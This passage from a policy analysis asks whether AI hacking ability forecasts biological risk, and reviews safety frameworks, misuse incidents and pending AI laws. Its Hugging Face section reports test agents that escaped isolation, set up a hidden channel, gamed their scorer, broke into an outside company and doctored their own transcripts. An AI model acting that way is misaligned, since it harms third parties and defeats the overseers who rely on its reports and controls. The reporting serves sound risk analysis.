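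This supports the view that biology was ahead, at least in knowledge. But like the test record, the post mostly compares biology questions with hands-on cyber tasks. Anthropic also wrote in the post that its biology research was part of the reason it expected to need ASL-3 soon, and it applied ASL-3 two months later. Treating the test scores and the declaration as separate signs that biology came first therefore counts much of the same evidence twice.

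### Persuasion and other missing thresholds

The table has no row for persuasion, mainly because most companies have no threshold for it. OpenAI used to have one in its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, which tracked persuasion along with cyber, CBRN and autonomy and graded each from Low to Critical. OpenAI gave its first "Medium" rating for persuasion to GPT-4o in August 2024, for CBRN to o1-preview in September, for autonomy to o3-mini in January 2025, and for cyber to the deep research model in February. Cyber was therefore the last of the four to reach Medium, but that rating did not stop a release, and the criteria for it had little in common across the four fields.

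In April 2025 OpenAI revised the framework, dropped the Medium level and stopped tracking persuasion. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The revised framework lists criteria for the risks it tracks, such as being plausible, measurable and severe. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that the framework doesn't explain why the excluded risks don't meet these criteria.

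Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a critical level for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The first version, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, confirms that the April 2026 version still includes manipulation. The company calls its work on this risk exploratory. In its first published result, Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than a comparison without generative AI, but not significantly more effectively than earlier models, and it didn't reach the alert threshold. This fits the experiments with volunteers, in which persuasiveness changed little between 2025 and 2026.

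Google's testers found that the model was below the threshold on that date. OpenAI's silence since April 2025 is not evidence that its models are below a threshold, because it stopped tracking persuasion as a category. Someone who listed every declared threshold in order would conclude that persuasion comes after biology, cyber and AI research, even though models were already out-arguing world champion debaters in text by 2026. If OpenAI had kept the category, it might have had to rate a model High by then. Among the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues studied, only Google covered manipulation as well as cyber, CBRN and AI research.

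Autonomous replication has also nearly disappeared from the record. Google's framework listed autonomy as a separate field in 2024, but the February 2025 version has AI research and deceptive behaviour instead. OpenAI's framework lists replication as one of several risks from autonomy. None of the seven decisions in the table concerns a model's ability to copy itself, so we can't use company declarations to determine whether replication follows cyber capability.

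### How precisely companies define their thresholds

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) lists six companies' cyber thresholds side by side. Most describe either a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or a model that carries out a whole attack without human help, but the details differ considerably. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, who uses a model to discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. One of Meta's is met by a model that can break into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish. Another concerns large-scale fraud and scams, which most people would call a danger of persuasion.

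The forum acknowledges that nobody has defined the "significant" or "meaningful" uplift on which companies promise to act, so each company has to judge for itself how much uplift qualifies. Companies also lack an agreed standard for a well-defended target. When Mythos took over AISI's undefended corporate network, one company could reasonably have decided that this crossed its threshold, while another could have dismissed it. The forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence because a single test is unlikely to be enough, but it says it is unclear which combination would be.

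Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI judge the twelve frameworks more harshly. They scored each one on 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33 and Google DeepMind 20, and the median was 18. Eight of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less for putting numbers on their thresholds. One of the few thresholds with numbers is OpenAI's for AI self-improvement, which a model would cross if it helped produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and kept that up for several months. The scores involve some subjective judgement and measure what companies wrote down rather than what they do, but the written definition is what matters for working out when a capability arrived.

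Some thresholds also depend on competitors, because Anthropic and OpenAI reserve the right to judge their safeguards against what other developers do. For example, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without meeting them. The same capability could then lead to different safeguards depending on who released first.

Companies also revise their thresholds, and this alone can reverse the apparent trend. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's CBRN alert threshold in the summer of 2025. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not, although it scored significantly higher on one set of biology benchmarks and about the same on virology troubleshooting. Between the two releases, Google had rewritten its framework to focus on expected real-world harm instead of capability alone. In cyber, Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 4 of Google's 12 hardest challenges,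 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 on what appears to be the same set. Both models had the same official status, at the alert threshold and below the critical level. Google had also added 13 harder challenges by then, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish.

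## Where misuse and accidents appeared first

Companies set thresholds to act before harm occurs, so actual harm gives another way to order the capabilities. By December 2026, criminals and spies had used AI in many damaging cyber attacks, and AI agents had carried out a serious one that nobody had asked for. No AI-assisted biological attack was publicly known, and no model appeared to have copied itself into the outside world unprompted. Influence is harder to place because people used AI for it on a huge scale, but hardly anyone measured the results.

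### Cyber attacks by people

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out largely autonomous attacks. By August 2026, every type of attacker Anthropic investigated was working in a similar way, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In most of these operations, AI did much of the scouting, breaking in and stealing, while people chose the targets and looked through the stolen data.

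One Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than twenty organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Whenever a security product detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-extortion collective, stole login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

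These attackers all used Anthropic's ordinary Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Mythos or a similar model, so the damage didn't depend on the exploit-writing skill that set Mythos apart in April. Anthropic thinks the main danger is that AI makes every stage of an attack faster and cheaper, which it considers a bigger danger than AI's ability to write exploits in bulk. The first warning of AI-assisted hacking came several months before Mythos.

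The UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a similar pattern on 24 November 2026, reporting "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they used existing techniques, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

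The rise began about five months after Mythos was announced, but it may have had more to do with how fast hacking skill spreads to cheap models. According to Epoch AI, the open-weight GLM 5.2 roughly matched the hacking ability of Anthropic models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap is stable, tests of the best models give some warning of what ordinary criminals will soon be able to do. Cyber scores would then be a leading indicator of cyber harm, which would be useful, but this is a much smaller claim than the one about biology.

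### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known accident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and other models on a hacking benchmark. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into its systems, using at least three previously unknown security flaws in the two companies' systems, according to Epoch AI.

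Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. They tried to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As a group they got further than any could have alone, partly because some agents ran experiments that put their own scores at risk. Testing agents one at a time may therefore understate what many can do together.

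### Biology

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence about its own platform before. The research concerned chikungunya virus, bird flu, the family of viruses that includes smallpox, animal venoms, and redesigned toxins. The users were working scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, and several had links to state or military institutions.

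Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. All of this research could also lead to vaccines or medicines. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

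The amount of help varied. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its better models, so the researcher had to use two weak ones. Anthropic thinks these models provided mostly clerical help. In the smallpox-family case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The filters hardly interfered with the work on venoms and toxins, because Anthropic designed them to stop novices from recreating known weapons, and the people doing this work were specialists studying new compounds.

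Both sets of cases come from one company over the same months, so they are easier to compare than reports from different sources. Anthropic found completed thefts with identifiable victims in cyber, whereas in biology it found planning, data analysis and writing by people who may have had no harmful purpose.

Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, gave a similar account in October. He said that AI was "already supercharging" some threats, especially in cybersecurity, but that its potential to help make destructive bioweapons had not yet been realised, according to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). Bioweapons were still his greatest concern about misuse. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) adds that MI5 had caught potential attackers using AI to improve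 their reconnaissance and methods. MI5 doesn't publish its evidence, so outsiders can't check how close any of them came to carrying out an attack.

### Political advertising and fraud

Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the American midterm elections of November 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). The multiple is large because the 2024 total was at most about $62,000. Campaigns adopted the technology quickly, but the spending figures don't measure whether the advertisements changed any votes. Some of the advertisements weren't deceptive. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) describes uses ranging from replacements for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate.

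Researchers can't measure the effect from the election results either. About 90 per cent of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, and the Democrats won both houses of Congress, but the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Measuring the effect would require showing the advertisements in some randomly chosen areas and not in others. The experiments with volunteers can't replace such a test, because most of them tested conversations with a model, while the campaigns mostly paid for videos.

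Fraud is a clearer case of harm. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that built more than twenty dating apps and advertised the people on them as real. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas on these apps talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy credits to keep chatting after using up their allowance. The studio also hired real people for live video calls, which the personas couldn't do, and mixed them in with the personas at a ratio of about one to three. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much money the users lost.

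The studio's methods weren't new. In 2025, Anthropic had found a tool that wrote dating messages for scammers, so harm from AI deception may be about as old as harm from autonomous hacking. Whether harm from persuasion came after harm from hacking depends on whether fraud counts as persuasion. The fraud required only a model that could keep thousands of ordinary conversations going, not one that could out-argue a champion debater.

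### Replication

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a model copying itself to outside computers without being told to and then keeping itself running. Models have done parts of this in component tests and staged experiments, all set up by people.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached outside computers, but METR's main findings are about cheating and tampering with records, not copies of the models. Activity fell off after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, which suggests that they had not arranged to keep running elsewhere.

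Their projects outlasted individual agents, though. The agent that started the main message board passed its research to a new agent, which took over much of the organising. CSIS also cites a timeline in which agents in training had earlier set up a similar channel. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used and resumed training, and agents rebuilt the channel within days. A model may therefore not need to copy its own weights to continue a project its developer has tried to stop, as long as the developer keeps starting new agents that can find the old ones' notes.

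Human criminals have already run AI at someone else's expense, which a self-sustaining model would also need to do. One ShinyHunters affiliate stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, examines how hacking agents could support themselves through fraud, by secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers, or by exploiting cloud services. It treats a lasting loss of control over such agents as a tail risk, unlikely but very severe.

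### Ladders and gates

The ladder in CSIS's account helps explain why harm arrives in a different order from ability. The ladder leads to a gate, the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and AI adds some of the missing rungs. A gate's height reflects only how hard it is to reach, not how bad the outcome would be.

The table applies this to actors like those in the incidents above, plus a novice.

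| Actor and aim | Rungs already there | Rungs that AI adds | Rungs still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion gang seeking customer data | Some stolen logins, buyers for the data | Understanding unfamiliar systems, writing tools, working around the clock | Few, if the victim has weak defences |
| Novice seeking to cause an outbreak | Internet access | Advice and written protocols | Materials, a laboratory, practical skill |
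| State laboratory seeking a more dangerous virus | Trained staff, equipment, samples | Planning, analysis, faster writing | Successful experiments |
| Political group seeking votes | Money, advertising space | Cheap video and text | Voters who pay attention and change their minds |
| AI agent seeking to survive on its own | A running copy, some tools | Hacking and planning skill | Its own weights, lasting computing power, nobody who shuts it down |

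Harm from AI misuse appeared first in cyber because AI supplies most of what an extortion gang lacked, while a novice attempting a biological attack still needs a laboratory, however good the model is at virology. This is consistent with models doing well on written tests in biology earlier than in cyber.

The table also shows why a warning about "AI and biology" is too broad, since the novice and the state laboratory could use the same model and still face very different obstacles. CSIS thinks AI is more likely to strengthen a well-equipped laboratory or a skilled insider than to let a novice make a weapon, and all five of Anthropic's biology cases involved trained researchers.

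Rungs can also change without a model getting any better at hacking. Jason Kaelber, who researches AI-assisted bioengineering, gives an example from harmless protein design in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026). Around 2022, a laboratory using the best methods had to test about 1,000 designs on average to get one working protein. By 2025, it had to test about two. AI therefore reduces the physical work in biology even though it can't do that work itself.

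Kaelber still thinks AI won't let anyone make viruses without access to vital parts of the biology supply chain. He also argues that stronger safeguards on frontier language models would do less to prevent biological threats than cyber threats, because other AI tools matter most for biological design. If he is right, language models' hacking scores are an even worse guide to biological danger, since some of that danger comes from systems that don't hack.

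### What incident records miss

Even if AI helped hackers and biological attackers equally, we would expect to see cyber incidents first, because cyber attacks are much more common. Suppose AI became able, on the same day, to enable 200 cyber attacks a year and one biological attack every five years. On average, the first cyber attack would come after about two days and the first biological attack after five years. An observer would conclude that the cyber capability arrived five years before the biological one, although they arrived together.

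The same reasoning shows how little we can learn from the absence of biological attacks. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is

e^(−rT)

Two years without a serious biological attack would be only weak evidence that AI hasn't raised the risk. If such attacks happened on average once in ten years without AI, and AI might have doubled the rate to once in five, the chance of two years without one would be 82 per cent at the old rate and 67 per cent at the doubled rate. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that AI had or hadn't doubled the rate would, after those two years, still give a 45 per cent chance that it had. A model could also be able to help with an attack long before anyone who wanted to carry one out used it.

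A doubling in cyber incidents would show up quickly. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. If about 200 incidents occur independently each year, chance alone would typically move the total by only about 14 either way. A rise to 400 would be far too large to attribute to chance, although it wouldn't prove that AI was responsible.

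Computers also keep records of activity. After the July attack, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. An outbreak has no such log, and a deliberate release of a virus that already circulates could look natural. Influence may be hardest to trace, because people rarely know exactly what changed their minds.

Reports from AI companies also have gaps. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical misuse. When it looked at 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science. It also sees only what happens on its own models. The platform behind the chikungunya case began sending more permissive models the questions that Claude would refuse, and its operator returned within days of being banned. An attacker who runs an open-weight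 model on a private computer leaves no record with any developer.

These gaps probably leave more cases undetected in biology than in cyber. A hacked company usually learns of the attack eventually, whichever model the attacker used, but a dangerous experiment can go unnoticed. Anthropic also warns that skilled researchers can present harmful work as medicine, and that some may not know its real purpose. Thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

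The Hugging Face record has weaknesses too. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They didn't examine earlier incidents during training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Some of the evidence was false, because the agents under investigation had tried to alter their own transcripts and succeeded in small ways in about 7 per cent of those METR evaluated. METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents and acknowledged that a full one could take weeks or months (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

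### Hacking and loss of control

The Hugging Face attack is much better evidence of a link between cyber and loss of control than of a link between cyber and biology. Developers control their models largely through software, including sealed test environments, access permissions, activity logs and automated scorers. A model that is good at hacking can attack all of these controls, but hacking skill doesn't give anyone a pathogen or a laboratory.

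The attack depended on the agents' choices as well as their skill. Agents joined it even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Epoch AI argues that earlier tests had made the models' ability to carry out such an attack unsurprising, but that whether they would choose to do so was a separate question. Earlier cheating gave a better warning of that choice. The UK AI Security Institute had seen a model respond to an accidentally impossible challenge by trying to get into the testing system, and weeks before the attack, OpenAI's agents had coordinated to cheat during training.

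The setting may make the link look stronger than it is. OpenAI was running a hacking test with safeguards disabled, so hacking was the obvious way for the agents to cheat. Agents doing office work might cheat just as often but less dramatically. CSIS notes that other models have since escaped from tests, but those were also cyber tests. An agent that broke out while doing a job unrelated to security would be stronger evidence.

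One of METR's investigators nevertheless calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The attack warns of what capable agents may do when they can't complete a task honestly. Its only connection to biology is that hacking and biology both draw on general reasoning. Anthropic found that a model trained on a frontier model's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology or cyber even when those answers contain little about either subject. If general reasoning carries over that easily, a rise in a model's reasoning scores is a reason to check its biology skills, even if it has never hacked a system.

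## What a cyber warning can do for policy

Governments have to act before anyone can settle whether an AI's skill at hacking predicts its skill at biology. How useful a cyber warning is to them depends on what they would do differently after hearing it and whether it comes early enough for them to do it.

### The case for listening

SecureBio argues, in part, that policymakers tend to respond to AI only after a surprise. Mythos surprised them, although security experts had warned for years that models were passing the relevant milestones. SecureBio expects the same to happen with biology and wants governments to prepare now. For example, it proposes independent biology tests for any model the US government buys, and legal protection for developers that submit to testing and fix the problems it finds.

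The Economist took a more alarming view on 7 May 2026, a month after the Mythos announcement. Its editorial, *The world must stop AI from empowering bioterrorists* (2026), argues that one engineered virus might kill billions, which would leave no room to learn from mistakes. AI may help defenders much less in biology than in cyber, because programmers can fix software quickly but nobody can patch the human body. The editorial calls for governments to limit access to any model that might enable bioterrorism until researchers invent better safeguards.

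In November, Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese technology company Tencent, warned that AI's cyber and biological capabilities would "reach a threshold where they can actually cause harm". According to BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026), he also thinks biological capabilities may be more complicated to manage.

Of these, only SecureBio infers anything about biology from cyber capability, and it relies on the chart criticised earlier. The Economist's main evidence is that Mythos solved a third of the hardest bioinformatics problems, which is itself a biology result (Opus 4.6 had solved almost as many). Yao mentions the two capabilities together but doesn't infer one from the other. Both The Economist and Yao could have given the same warning if Mythos had been mediocre at hacking.

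Mythos did get governments' attention, however. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in American AI policy after April, most visibly among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI. A shock in one field can make officials take another field seriously, even if it is a poor predictor of what will happen there.

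### Two ways it could mislead

SecureBio concedes that the threshold for danger was better defined in cyber than it would be in biology. It expects biological risk to emerge gradually as models give more help, so policymakers may be unsure both what should count as dangerous and when it will arrive. A hacking score can't help them decide what counts as dangerous, because an official who hears that biology is next still doesn't know whether to worry about novices following protocols or state laboratories redesigning viruses.

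The absence of a cyber warning could be worse, because officials might take it as a sign that a model is safe in other areas. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent limited the cybersecurity data in Hy4's training to reduce misuse. BigGo Finance reports that the company removed the model's hacking abilities and kept its defensive ones. A low hacking score for Hy4 would be the result of these choices. Tencent also says the model is far below high-risk levels in biology because it can't turn basic knowledge into usable protocols. That may be true, but only biology tests can confirm it.

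A regulator who tested models for biological capabilities only after a cyber warning might not have tested Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately didn't train it on cyber tasks, yet it beat GPT-5.5 on difficult problems in biological data analysis.

### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much an alarm should change someone's mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance that a dangerous biological ability arrives within a year. Suppose too that the cyber alarm has a 90 per cent chance of sounding if the ability will arrive in that time, and a 60 per cent chance if it won't.

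Out of 100 such worlds, the ability arrives in 20, and the alarm sounds in 18 of those. It also sounds in 48 of the other 80. The chance that the ability is coming, given the alarm, is therefore

18 / (18 + 48) = 27%

This is a small rise from 20 per cent, even though the alarm catches nine out of ten real cases. The rise is small because the alarm also sounds in so many of the worlds where the ability doesn't arrive. If it sounded in only 20 per cent of those worlds, it would give 16 false alarms instead of 48, and the probability would rise to 18/34, or 53 per cent.

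Silence also carries information:

| How often the alarm sounds if the ability is coming | How often it sounds if not | Probability after an alarm | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 90% | 20% | 53% | 3% |
| 65% | 60% | 21% | 18% |

The last row assumes that developers often suppress hacking skill, as Tencent did. The alarm then misses more real cases, so its silence is almost no evidence of safety. An official who still believed the 90 per cent figure would think the risk had fallen to 6 per cent when it was really 18 per cent.

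Nobody can estimate these rates properly, because there have been so few cyber jumps. The false alarm rate is probably closer to 60 per cent than to 20, because a developer can set off the alarm just by training a model harder on hacking. An alarm tied to a fixed test also stops being useful once models can complete the whole test. According to Meserole, Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, so an alarm based on that benchmark could not have detected any further improvement after April.

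Forecasters can also easily count the same news twice. Suppose a forecaster raises the probability from 20 to 27 per cent after coding and mathematics scores leap. If a leap in hacking then comes from the same general progress, the probability should stay at 27. Applying the first row of the table again would wrongly raise it to 36. If Meserole is right that the spring models' cyber skill was on trend, forecasters who had watched the trend had little reason to change their minds about biology in April.

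### Testing, preparation and restriction

A warning is useful only if it changes a decision. As with company safeguards, a measure makes sense once the probability of harm exceeds the measure's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose that ratio is 1 per cent for extra testing, 10 per cent for preparation and 50 per cent for restricting a model.

At a probability of 20 per cent, a government should already be testing and preparing. The weaker alarm raises the probability to 27 per cent, which changes none of the three decisions, while the stronger one raises it only just enough for restrictions. The absence of an alarm would have a larger effect, because the probability would fall to 6 or 3 per cent and the government would stop preparing. In this example, the cyber alarm therefore influences policy mostly when its absence leads officials to relax, but its absence is also the result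 they have least reason to trust.

Real costs and losses would be different, but the three measures clearly need different amounts of evidence.

Even weak evidence can justify **more testing**. If a model beats the cyber trend or makes a leap in coding, that is a good reason to repeat its biology and autonomy tests at once. Even the laboratory trial of novices cost only $1.9 million, which is trivial compared with the cost of an epidemic. But making a cyber alarm a condition for testing would be dangerous, because a developer could then avoid biology tests by removing the model's hacking skill.

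**Preparation** requires a plausible risk, and AI models' scores on biology tests already show one. A typical measure is DNA screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check each sequence for dangerous material and check who is buying it. The Economist favours rules that would restrict these services to established researchers. Such rules would also hinder attackers who don't use AI, so their value doesn't depend on an accurate forecast of AI progress. But SecureBio reports that models are getting better at evading screening systems, so someone has to keep testing those systems against new models.

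**Restricting a model** because of biological risk requires direct evidence about that model. A 53 per cent chance that some model will become dangerous within a year doesn't show that this one is. Officials would want biology tests, preferably including laboratory work, and evidence that the safeguards fail. One relevant study, cited by The Economist, found that 90 per cent of novices extracted virology answers from models that should have refused, though those answers may not be enough for a novice to do the work. Restrictions also take a useful tool away from medical researchers, which is another reason not to impose them based on a hacking score.

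### Lead time and preparation time

Even an accurate warning can arrive too late. If it comes 12 months before the danger and preparation takes 18 months, the preparation finishes six months late, or nine months late if officials first need three months to decide.

Many preparations for biological threats look slow. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends upgrading wastewater and air monitoring across the United States, approving diagnostic tests that read all the genetic material in a sample, and securing capacity to make mRNA vaccines. These require construction, regulatory approval or long contracts, so governments can't complete them in the weeks that a software company needs to fix a serious flaw.

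Faster progress shortens the warning. Suppose a capability doubles every *d* months and an alarm sounds when it reaches a fraction *f* of the dangerous level. The lead time is then

lead time = d × log₂(1/f)

An alarm set at a quarter of the dangerous level goes off two doublings before that level is reached. AISI first estimated that cyber time horizons doubled every eight months, which would give 16 months of warning. Its later estimate of 4.7 months cuts the warning to about nine months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the spring models then exceeded even that trend.

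To give 18 months of warning, the alarm would have to sound at about a fourteenth of the dangerous level at the faster rate of progress, compared with about a fifth at the slower rate. But an alarm set that low will sound in many more cases where nothing dangerous follows within the year. Faster progress therefore makes it harder for officials to get an alarm that is both early and selective. It makes more sense to start the slowest preparations without waiting for any alarm.

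### What happened after Mythos and Fable

The American response to Mythos began when Anthropic decided to let defenders use it first. SecureBio thinks this worked, but only because one company chose to act responsibly.

About two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Fable had the same underlying capabilities as Anthropic's restricted model but more safeguards. Officials feared that users could "jailbreak" it, or trick it into ignoring those safeguards.

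On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the restricted model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. SecureBio says the department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology. The order treated merely using a model as such a transfer, and it was unclear whether the law allowed that.

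In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after imposing them. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. He attributed the decision to the "diversion risks now presented by" the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

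None of the conditions sets a level of capability, so other developers can't tell from them what would trigger another order. But the government began to set up a more regular process with an executive order, under which developers can voluntarily offer it their most advanced models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite optimal. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

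Both of the main restrictions concerned cyber, so neither was a test of whether cyber capability can serve as a warning about biology. Anthropic held back Mythos because of its results on direct hacking tests. The government restricted Fable because it doubted the safeguards. It communicated those doubts in informal talks, so its decision had less public evidence behind it than Anthropic's, even though it was more drastic.

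Staged access would also be less useful in biology. A bank that gets a hacking model two months early can use it to find and fix flaws before criminals have a similar tool. A vaccine laboratory with the same head start might design a promising vaccine, but it could hardly test, manufacture and distribute it in that time. The delay would mainly give governments time to examine the model and decide who should have it.

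### Where laws draw the line

The main laws and bills specify separately which models or developers they cover and which dangers those developers must look for. They mostly define coverage by a rough measure of general capability or company size, and the dangers by a list of domains.

| Rule | Who or what it covers | Dangers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
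| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers with large revenues | Mass death, injury or property damage from a single incident |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million | Similar to California's, without the single-incident limit |
| FRONTIER Act, version of July 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for the biggest developers | Weapons assistance, including cyber weapons; serious crimes by an unsupervised model; escape from control |

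FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June draft with the laws of California and New York. Unlike the state laws, the draft doesn't require actual harm in its definition of the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. If developers report only after a death or a large loss, their reports can't give early warning of the first one. But the draft leaves out a case that the state laws include, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. After the Hugging Face break-in, that looks like a serious omission.

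The July version of the FRONTIER Act is more specific about what counts as a catastrophe. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the threshold as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The heaviest duties apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. These developers must hire a licensed outside verifier. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

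The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding, would last 90 days, and could continue only if the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Under these rules, a jump in a model's hacking ability would support an order about cyber, but would be very hard to use as proof of an imminent biological catastrophe.

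A compute threshold is useful because the developer knows how much compute a model used before anyone tests it. But compute is a poor measure of general capability. Meserole warns that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards. A distilled model might also stay below the threshold. The July bill would let officials raise the threshold but apparently not lower it, which would be a problem if smaller models became dangerous.

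By 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. None of the three would override stronger state laws, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act and the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) counts three state laws for frontier developers that the June draft could have displaced. Bullock considered that draft the best federal framework proposed up to July,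 but thought that overriding state law made it harmful on balance.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. This leaves companies to set many of the capability thresholds, with the inconsistencies described earlier. None of these rules appears to use a score in one domain to trigger action in another.

### A general index or direct tests

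A general capability index is the simplest alternative to a cyber warning. Because it draws on many tests, a developer can't prevent a warning by removing one skill from a model. But it can miss large differences in a particular field, as happened with the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did well on general benchmarks. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then jointly tested its hacking ability. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. On the simulated corporate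 network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

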